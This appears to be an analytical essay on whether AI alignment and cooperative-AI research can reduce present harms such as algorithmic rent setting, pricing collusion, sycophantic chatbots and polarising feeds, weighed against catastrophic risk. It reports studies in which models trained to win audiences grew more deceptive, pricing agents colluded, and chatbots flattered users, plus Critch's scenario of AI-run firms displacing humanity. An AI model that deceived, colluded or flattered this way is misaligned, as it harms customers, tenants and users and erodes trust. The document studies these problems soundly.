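| AI speeds up an old social problem | Landlords pooling private data to set rents; firms hiring fewer beginners | The software may make the problem different in kind |

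OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is good evidence that the company hadn't wanted its effects. There is no such evidence for Twitter, whose ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

The harm to a replaced worker is harder to classify. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year and replaces her with software that does the same work for $10,000. The firm gains $40,000 a year. If she finds another job at $42,000, she loses $8,000, and she and the firm together are $32,000 better off. If she never works again, she loses $50,000, and together they are $10,000 worse off.

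The software is directly aligned in both cases. Korinek and Balwit count losses like hers as a pecuniary externality, a harm caused by a change in prices, here the price of labour. They don't conclude that the firm should have kept her, because social alignment requires only the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, and a system that creates a lot of value may be worth some lost jobs. But they think society needs new norms on when AI developers should compensate affected workers. Whether her case is a social failure therefore depends largely on what happens to her afterwards, which the hiring studies didn't track.

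Hiring may also involve a coordination problem. Every firm will need experienced bookkeepers in ten years, but each would rather hire them from a competitor than train a beginner whose work software can already do. If all firms do this, they will all be short of experienced bookkeepers. The fall in young people's hiring fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with firms needing fewer people.

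A price-setting program is a hard case for a different reason, because its harm comes from successful coordination. For competing petrol stations, the temptation to undercut each other is a coordination problem. Programs that keep the price high solve it, and drivers pay more as a result. Calling this a coordination failure would be misleading, and research that made AI systems better at cooperating could make the harm worse. It isn't clearly misalignment either, since the program fails an owner who wanted to compete honestly but serves one who is delighted with her margins, at other people's expense.

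### A game between two platforms

In other cases, competition hurts the competitors themselves. Suppose two platforms compete for the same readers, and each chooses whether to promote accurate or sensational content. The table shows their profits, with platform A's first.

| | B is accurate | B is sensational |
|---|---|---|
| **A is accurate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is sensational** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

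If B is accurate, A earns 3 by being accurate and 4 by being sensational. If B is sensational, A earns 1 by being accurate and 2 by being sensational. A therefore earns 1 more by being sensational, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose to be sensational and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been accurate.

Suppose each platform now gets an AI system with perfect direct alignment. Each system works out which content earns its owner the most and promotes it, so both platforms still earn 2, and they probably reach that outcome sooner than if people chose the posts. Neither system has a fault for an engineer to fix. An owner who cares about accuracy can tell her system to promote accurate content, but she will then earn 1 while her competitor earns 4.

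Changing the payoffs does help. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxes as one remedy for externalities. With a tax of 1.5 on sensational content, a platform whose rival is accurate earns 3 by being accurate and 2.5 by being sensational. If its rival is sensational, it earns 1 by being accurate and 0.5 by being sensational. Accuracy is now the better choice whatever the other platform does, so neither has to pay the tax.

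Repeating the game can help too. If each platform responds to a rival's sensational content by being sensational from then on, the first to become sensational gains 1 on the first day and loses 1 on every later day. A similar threat may keep petrol prices high, but here it benefits readers.

The table leaves out the readers, which can make an externality look like a coordination problem. If two sensational platforms earned 3.5 each instead of 2, neither owner would want an agreement to be accurate, and only the readers would lose. The platforms would then have no coordination problem, and any pressure to change would have to come from outside. Twitter's experience suggests that real platforms may be closer to this case, though time on a site is only a rough guide to profit.

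### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried to show that competition can also change how a model behaves. They had a language model write two sales pitches for the same product, based on a real Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, each played by another language model with its own biography, commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitches. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, a third model compared pitches for new products with the original descriptions and flagged any misrepresentation.

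They did the same with campaign statements and simulated voters, and with social media posts about news articles and simulated users. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. The headline results are:

- a 6.3% gain in sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing;
- a 4.9% gain in votes, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language;
- a 7.5% gain in engagement, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

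These percentages need some care. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to a low starting point, and two of the three comparisons combine results from different training runs. The gain in votes, for example, comes from the model Llama and the 22.3% from the model Qwen. Results from the same model and the same training, the version that included comments, give a clearer picture:

| Trained to win | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
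|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Attention | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After it was trained to win, Llama misrepresented the product in about 26 of every 1,000 sales pitches, up from 23. Qwen's inaccurate posts increased much more, from 17 to 48 in every 1,000. Some of the errors were small, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more attention, so training a model to win doesn't always make it less honest.

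The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of biography, misrepresentation and populist language still rose by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Both models were small even by the standards of 2025, and most of the evidence comes from simulated people. In the one test with humans, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they only said which product they would be more likely to buy. A pitch from one of the trained models described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A real customer might return such a case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that feedback from real people might reduce the dishonesty.

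The experiment is reasonable evidence that audience approval can be a bad proxy objective, even when a model is instructed to be truthful. It is weaker evidence of a race between companies, because it mainly compared a trained model with an untrained one. In the two-platform game, if only one shop uses the trained model, it wins about 56% of customers. This suggests that if its competitor adopts the same model, each should return to about half, and customers will read more false claims than before.

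### When several systems interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI systems into three types, according to the systems' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination** is a failure among systems that share a goal. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
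- **Conflict** happens when systems have partly different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The platforms that earn 2 each are an example. In a test by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared resources such as a lake full of fish, and even the best models used them up in nearly half of the runs.
- **Collusion** happens when systems cooperate although people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep petrol expensive. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover every form of it.

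Better AI should reduce miscoordination, because systems that communicate well can agree on which side of the road to pull over to. It won't necessarily reduce conflict or collusion, which come from the systems' goals. It could make both worse, for example by letting a fishing program empty the lake faster.

There is little evidence from real use. The experiments on driving and fishing used models that are now well out of date. Among the harms already measured, only the German petrol prices clearly involve several systems interacting, apart from the flash crash, where the system mainly responsible followed a fixed rule. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced AI agents as relatively rare. Governments have begun to prepare for more of them. Australia's industry department, for example, paid for *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (Reid, O'Callaghan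 and colleagues, 2026).

Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough, because capable systems that serve their users faithfully can still produce a disaster together, even when the users want nearly the same things. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a similar argument four years earlier. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will keep going if one person wanders off, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

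Competition between companies can work the same way. In Critch's main story, firms adopt AI management software because firms without it fall behind. They gradually trade more with each other and depend less on people, until nobody can stop them and humanity dies out. The ending is the same whether the software replaces managers or engineers first, because the pressure to produce doesn't change. Making one company's software safer wouldn't prevent this, since a less careful competitor would take that company's place. Critch recommends both reducing the competitive pressure and improving each system, and regards the two as complementary.

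The mechanism in that story, though not its ending, can support an argument that assumes there is no chance of AGI, because the same mechanism explains why either platform would lose out if it alone were accurate.

A good reply to this argument is that direct alignment may itself help people to coordinate. An AI adviser that served its owner well would point out that both platforms are earning 2 when they could earn 3, and two owners can meet and sign an agreement. But ten thousand online sellers would find this much harder. An agreement also doesn't protect anyone outside it. For example, if the law allowed it, a faithful adviser to a petrol station would recommend a deal with its rivals to keep prices high.

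Better alignment can increase the harm to others. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. A partly aligned one is useful enough that people will deploy it without being able to trust it, since much of the risk falls on others. Krueger has existential risk in mind, but the reasoning also applies to hiring tools. Employers won't buy one that picks useless staff, but they may well buy one that picks good staff and turns away equally good women. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch makes the general point that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help people regardless of how others apply it.

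### Is this only monopoly and weak regulation?

Much of this damage seems to come from problems that long predate AI. Landlords could share information by telephone, employers rejected women without software, and newspapers printed scandal because it sold. A sceptic can say that the real causes are monopoly, inequality and weak regulation, and that "misalignment" is just a new name for them.

Narrow definitions of alignment support the sceptic. Korinek and Balwit quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who counts an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By that standard, software that raises rents for landlords who want higher rents is aligned. Hammond and colleagues also use "alignment" in this thin sense, but note that some writers use a thick sense, which also requires the system's behaviour to be good.

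Explanations that go beyond single systems can lead to the same objection. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped Critch develop the idea of these processes, writes that the place to look is market structure: whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture the regulator, and whether there are unions. Competition lawyers and trade unionists have been asking those questions for a century or more, and they may not need help from alignment researchers.

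The best reply is that AI makes old problems so much faster and larger that the protections that used to contain them fail. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. If following one person takes ten police officers, a force of 1,000 can follow at most 100 people, and the law hardly needs to forbid following everyone. Once AI can do the watching cheaply, that limit disappears and society needs a rule to replace it. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Anyone could have done this by telephone, but few people would have bothered. If hundreds of diners have such assistants, restaurants will be fully booked while many of their tables sit empty.

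Rent setting has changed similarly, since a landlord with a telephone could not have tracked competing buildings across a whole city every day. Software therefore plausibly adds to the harm, so that monopoly alone does not fully explain it. AI's contribution to hiring discrimination is less clear. A biased tool can repeat one mistake across thousands of applications, but the prejudiced managers it replaces may have done as much harm in total.

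The reply doesn't show that misalignment is the cause, since a technology can make a problem faster and larger for other reasons. For example, a ban on pooling landlords' private data works the same way whether the software is a language model or a spreadsheet.

The share of the damage that comes from misalignment or failed coordination, *m*, therefore depends heavily on the definition of alignment. The White House estimated that pricing software cost tenants $3.8 billion in 2023. For that loss, *m* is about zero if alignment means doing what the operator wants, because the landlords got what they wanted, but it could be close to one if alignment includes social alignment. Someone defending the argument may choose either definition but must use the same one for the harms and the research. Counting the tenants' losses under the wider definition supports work on competition law, taxes and social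 norms as well as on software. It doesn't support training models to follow their operators' instructions more closely, which would help the landlords.

The narrow definition still covers the sycophantic ChatGPT update and biased tools like Ted's, where the people in charge wanted something better than they got. These are the clearest cases for technical alignment research, but there is no good estimate of how much harm either does. The effects on rents and petrol margins have been estimated in money, but they are among the weakest examples of a system failing its operator.

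## Can alignment and coordination research reduce these harms?

The remedy premise is that research on alignment and coordination can reduce these harms. The most useful evidence comes from tests with people using real products, because a method can work on a benchmark without helping anyone. Researchers have run such tests on social media feeds and, to a lesser extent, on chatbots. The evidence on pricing still comes mostly from simulated markets and laboratory experiments.

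### Feeds with less hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 American X users without help from the company. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

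The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility.

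The 2.1 degrees could be anything from about 0.2 to 4.1. Anger also fell while participants were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. They did not use X significantly less.

A longer test found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own party. Stray works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is best known for alignment research, so this is a fairly direct case of the field addressing a present harm.

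One of the five alternatives rewarded agreement across political divides. A simple version would rank each post by its approval in whichever party likes it less. If 90% of one party and 10% of the other like a post attacking a politician, while 45% of each party like a post about flood defences, the flood defences post ranks first, with 45% against 10%. An ordinary ranking by average approval would put the attack first, with 50% against 45%. Stray and colleagues used a language model to predict which political posts both parties would value, and showed people those posts. Polarisation fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Two other alternatives had statistically significant effects. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from 95 credible outlets.

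Participants with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly. Because Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, one result below the usual 5% threshold is modest evidence by itself, but it fits what Piccardi and colleagues found.

Both studies may understate what a platform could do, because they changed feeds only on computers, not phones, and didn't change the incentives of the people who write the posts.

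Turning off the ranking seems to have less effect. A 2026 study in *Nature*, summarised by Nature Asia, found that switching X users from the ranked feed to a chronological one had little effect on their views or whom they followed. A law that makes platforms offer a chronological feed may therefore do little for people who have used the ranked one for years.

### Training chatbots to flatter less

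Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to give in when people pushed back, which they did most often in conversations about relationships. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios that imitated this pressure. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

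Anthropic tested the next model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship advice, and it improved on other subjects too. However, Anthropic had changed many things between the two models and acknowledges that it can't tell how much the new training contributed. It also didn't measure whether users behaved differently towards their partners.

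Academic researchers have run more controlled tests on smaller models. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, replaced the single training score with five, including one for resisting pressure and one for factual accuracy. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a test that used a form of pressure not included in the training.

A model that never changes its answer avoids sycophancy but is of little use, because it can't correct its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a train leaves at 9:30. It should keep that answer if the user merely insists on 9:00, but not if the user pastes in a new timetable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities. On one set of fact-checking questions, training a small Llama model to resist pressure made it abandon correct answers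 33 percentage points less often, but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence. Training for both goals at once still left a trade-off in seven of 16 combinations of model and question set. These models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at telling pressure from evidence.

Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from, which affects how to remove it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through the training of three open models and finds it well established before they learn from people's preferences. But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that before developers start training models to be assistants, the models rarely drop an answer they have given when someone objects. Both can be right, because assistant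 training usually starts with imitating example answers and uses people's preferences only later. If so, a company that stopped training on thumbs-up ratings would remove only part of the problem.

### Stopping pricing programs from colluding

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' simulated market with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty deducted from profits, and the penalty grew the further and longer prices stayed above the competitive level. The third was another seller, whose prices varied at random around the old competitive price. The table gives the results for the instruction that had led to the highest prices, on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

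| Remedy | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked although the models were not told about it and their only sign of it was that high prices had become less profitable. But Garra could calculate the competitive price because the market was simulated, whereas a regulator of real petrol stations would have to estimate it. Adding a seller needs no AI research, and competition policy has always tried to encourage it. The figures are only a first indication, because they come from one model and seven runs per remedy.

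Changing the tools firms use to set up their pricing may be easier. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build pricing algorithms in a laboratory market and varied features common in commercial software, including warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of the variations raised prices. Removing such features from real products might therefore lower prices, although the experiment did not test this with real firms.

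### What cooperative AI has delivered

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems and their users can achieve results that benefit everyone involved. It covers the miscoordination, conflict and collusion that Hammond and colleagues describe, as well as tools that help people reach agreements. Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol market as a case study, but economists discovered the higher margins there.

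The clearest result outside simulations concerns political discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes tests of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which works as follows:

1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts a statement that the whole group might accept.
3. The members criticise the draft.
4. The model revises it.

The machine found common ground better than human mediators did, and groups were less divided afterwards. Its revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, and people will disagree about whether that is a fault. Helping people find common ground benefits them, but it doesn't lower what they pay for rent or petrol.

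Much of the field is too young to judge. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, which covers the Cooperative AI Foundation's work to the end of 2024, reports that many of the projects the foundation funds haven't finished. *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) lists one that will test AI-assisted negotiation with frontline negotiators. In 2026 the foundation and its partners offered researchers up to $10 million to study large populations of interacting agents (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

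### AI that supports workers

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers have neglected jobs. They make five recommendations:

- support for workers who lose their jobs;
- promotion of workers' interests;
- open training data, with royalties for the people who created it;
- better ways to detect and watermark AI-generated material;
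- wider participation in making AI policy.

Detection and watermarking are technical research. The other four are mainly policies that a government could adopt without learning anything new about alignment. The paper argues for these proposals but does not test them.

Software designed to support workers would help an employee do the task instead of having them hand it over to the AI. The call centre assistant that made novices 30% more productive is close to this, but we can't tell from that result whether the firm then hired more novices. The payroll data are consistent with such designs protecting jobs, since young people's employment held up in jobs where people mostly use Claude for help. But the kind of job may determine how people use Claude, in which case redesigning the software wouldn't save the job.

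An experiment in schools suggests that a chatbot's design can affect how much beginners learn. Bastani and colleagues, whose work Hazra and colleagues cite, gave Turkish high school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had practised alone. A second version, which gave hints prepared by teachers and didn't give away answers, largely avoided this loss. Trainee bookkeepers might benefit from the same approach, but an employer who wants the accounts finished quickly may prefer the version that gives the answer.

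### The case of human feedback

Training on human feedback is the main historical example of alignment research that changed everyday products. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach programs goals that nobody can easily write down as a formula. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in explaining why this mattered. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A separate program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot learned to do whatever earned a high predicted score. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

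Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. On tasks that required working from a given text, the models trained on feedback made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses when asked to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT.

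The method therefore made products both more useful and less harmful, but it had drawbacks. Approval is a proxy objective, and Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that traces sycophancy partly to this training. The method also made language models pleasant to use, which probably helped start the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT. If that rush is one reason why firms hire fewer beginners, the research is responsible for part of that harm.

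Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that the research hadn't sped up AI much, because imitating good examples works nearly as well and companies would increasingly have adopted human feedback anyway. This is plausible, but it weakens the claimed benefit as much as the claimed harm. If companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots useful, they would probably have found another way to make them less toxic too.

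### Would companies fix the problems anyway?

A product that annoys its customers loses money, so its maker has a good reason to fix it without outside research. OpenAI, for example, took only days to withdraw the update that made its model flatter users. A fair estimate of *r*, the fraction of the damage that research could prevent, excludes improvements companies would have made anyway.

But the customers who tested the update had liked it. OpenAI already had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't included them in its pre-release checks, so in this case it needed to use research as much as to fund more of it. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a launch.

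Customers are also unlikely to complain about harm to someone else. The person on the other side of a quarrel never sees the chatbot's advice, and a tenant isn't the customer of the company that sells software to landlords. Even where a change might pay, companies don't necessarily find it. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the new feeds reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 20 seconds a day. (The ranking based on agreement was an exception, and reduced time on X.)

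### Does safety research only track capability?

Some research labelled as safety may only measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on safety benchmarks matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

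| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

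Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Their results weaken the case for separate safety funding where safety scores correlate strongly with capability, because a company that builds a more capable model will improve those scores anyway. The objection doesn't apply to bias, which correlates only weakly with capability, or to sycophancy, which was worse in more capable models. These are also two of the problems in which a system most clearly fails a well-meaning operator.

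All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend in sycophancy may not have lasted. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models and found no increase in sycophancy.

A later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that a safety benchmark's link with capability can depend on how its scores are combined. It examined R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. The main score had a correlation of 76% with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16%. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.69 out of 1, a higher score than five of the 21 real models. The study also found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. A company can therefore choose the benchmark on which it looks best,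 and a single safety score is poor evidence that research has reduced any harm.

### Can better alignment do more harm to others?

For some harms, *r* may even be negative. Suppose a rent-setting program raises each tenant's rent by $70 a month, but its errors cost landlords $10 a month per flat, so they use it for only 1,000 flats. If researchers halve the errors and landlords then use it for 2,000 flats, tenants' total losses double from $70,000 to $140,000 a month.

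One reply is that the same techniques can serve other people's interests. The language model in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment was used to find hostility, but with different instructions it could just as easily have found posts that keep people scrolling. Anthropic trained Claude to resist saying what users pressed it to say. This reply is right about the technology, but someone still has to want the socially aligned version. Anthropic had its own reasons to reduce flattery, whereas a landlord has no such reason to buy software that lowers the rent. Research of this kind will therefore help tenants only if a law or a court makes landlords use such software.

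### What research adds to ordinary regulation

For rents, ordinary competition law has already achieved more than alignment research, through the RealPage settlement.

Programs that arrive at high prices by themselves are harder for the law to deal with. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), collusion law is aimed at explicit agreements, so firms that reach the same prices without one are acting legally. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* argues that this gap is small, because programs collude only if their designers coordinate the settings, which would be an explicit agreement. That may be true of simple learning programs, but it is less convincing for language models because, as Garra notes, Fish and colleagues' main results held even when the competing agents differed.

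Research can give regulators a test for algorithmic collusion that they lack. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes proposals to examine the code of pricing programs or to run statistical tests on their prices. Hartline and colleagues' version checks whether a seller has repeatedly passed up more profitable prices. A petrol station would fail if it kept earning €18 an hour when its own data showed that undercutting its rival would have earned €25. The regulator doesn't have to find an agreement or establish what anyone intended. A complete ban on pricing algorithms would be simpler, but *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that it could also rule out programs that find competitive prices.

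Liability works best when one person has suffered a large loss and can prove the cause. It may suit the lawsuits over self-harm, if the courts accept them, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to use what researchers have learned. It does not help someone who has lost a friend after a chatbot took their side in a quarrel, because they will probably never know that the advice was to blame. Research has the most to add when small harms are spread over millions of users, because someone has to measure the harms and change the training. It also has the most to add on feeds, because letting a government dictate which political posts people see would be more dangerous than the posts themselves.

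Discrimination law already sets the rule for biased hiring tools. Research can help by producing better audits and tools that pass them, as long as employers run the audits.

Labour policy has a clear advantage over alignment research in helping young people who can't find a first job. A subsidy for firms that take on trainees helps whether the cause is AI, interest rates or a general hiring slump, so a government can offer one before economists agree on the cause. Alignment research has no tested remedy of comparable reach. Even if researchers designed software that made beginners worth hiring, an employer who could save $40,000 a year by replacing a bookkeeper might still need the subsidy to choose that software instead.

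## Should present harms or possible catastrophes come first?

A foundation with $100 million to spend might find a research project that would prevent more present harm than it costs. Funding it could still be a mistake if another project would do far more good with the same money. The worth premise compares the research only with ordinary alternatives, such as inspectors, but the strong conclusion also compares it with disaster prevention.

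### Certainty, feedback and justice

The most familiar reason for putting present harms first is that they are known to be real. Economists have measured the margins of German petrol stations, for example, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They point out that the chance of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, while probabilities about AGI come from polling experts about something that has never happened. Multiplying such an opinion by billions of lives produces what they call false precision.

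It is usually much clearer that a present harm exists than how large it is, and the effect of research on it is even less certain. Reasonable estimates of the harm to jobs, for example, range from almost nothing to a large sum. A project on present harms therefore also depends on guesses, though less extreme ones.

A better argument for putting present harms first is that researchers can find out whether their work succeeded. Piccardi and colleagues needed ten days to find out whether reordering people's feeds changed their feelings towards the other political party. If a funder backs ten such projects and eight fail, it can move the remaining money to the two that work. Nobody can run that test on research meant to prevent extinction, because if humanity is still here in 2050, it might have survived anyway. Researchers can check steps along the way, such as whether a method stops today's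 models from deceiving their testers, but they have to assume that the result will carry over to later systems.

The argument from justice is that some claims shouldn't be added up and weighed against others. Loi and colleagues favour a rights-based approach, under which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. They also think cost-benefit methods only look neutral, because lives are easier to count than dignity. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool has a claim against the employer, however many lives the money spent on meeting it might save in another project.

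Justice gives companies a strong reason to repair the damage they do, but it gives a research funder a weaker reason to prefer one project to another. A hospital that injures a patient owes that patient compensation, even if a vaccination campaign would save more lives for the same sum, but a charity that injured nobody is free to fund the vaccines. Justice can also support work on catastrophes, because a company that builds a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone exposes billions of people to that risk without asking them.

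### Scale, irreversibility and neglect

The case for putting catastrophes first starts with their size. A tiny reduction in the probability of a disaster that could kill everyone may save more lives on average than completely solving a smaller problem. People already reason this way when they insure their homes against fire, although most homes never burn down.

Catastrophes may also be impossible to correct. Societies fix many problems by writing rules after the harm has occurred. For example, landlords used RealPage's software for years before renters sued and the company had to change it. Nobody could make such corrections after human extinction, so the lack of feedback that makes this research hard to evaluate is also a reason to begin it early.

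How neglected a field is also matters, because a new dollar tends to do more where there are few researchers. The hundredth team to audit hiring tools will probably learn less than the first. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* cites philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. NASA spent $150 million on tracking asteroids and similar objects in 2019.

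This argument has weakened as funding has grown. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and they consider the resources behind such work outsized. Whether the money would otherwise have gone to present harms is a separate question. Some present harms are also neglected. For example, none of the hiring studies followed the young people who didn't get a job.

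### Counting only people alive today

Critics often assume that the case for focusing on catastrophes depends on longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, or even dominate it. On one well-known version, trillions of people could live good lives in future, so preventing extinction is worth almost any price. Shulman and Thornley think, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that democratic governments can't use this argument because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies where people train to rebuild civilisation, which voters would reject.

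They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, the method by which American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. They take Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.
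2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including monitoring waste water for new germs, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They assume that together these lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
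4. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses. That gives $1.27 trillion. Since agencies count later benefits for less, they discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, so the measures are worth their cost even if we give no weight to future generations.

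The result depends heavily on the assumption that the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, and with that figure and less cautious assumptions elsewhere, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But if the true figure were 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

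Shulman and Thornley also give no separate estimate of what spending on AI safety and governance would achieve. That spending accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and at the values they use, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This seems a low threshold, but a government that accepted the whole calculation could still fund the waste-water monitoring and leave out the AI research.

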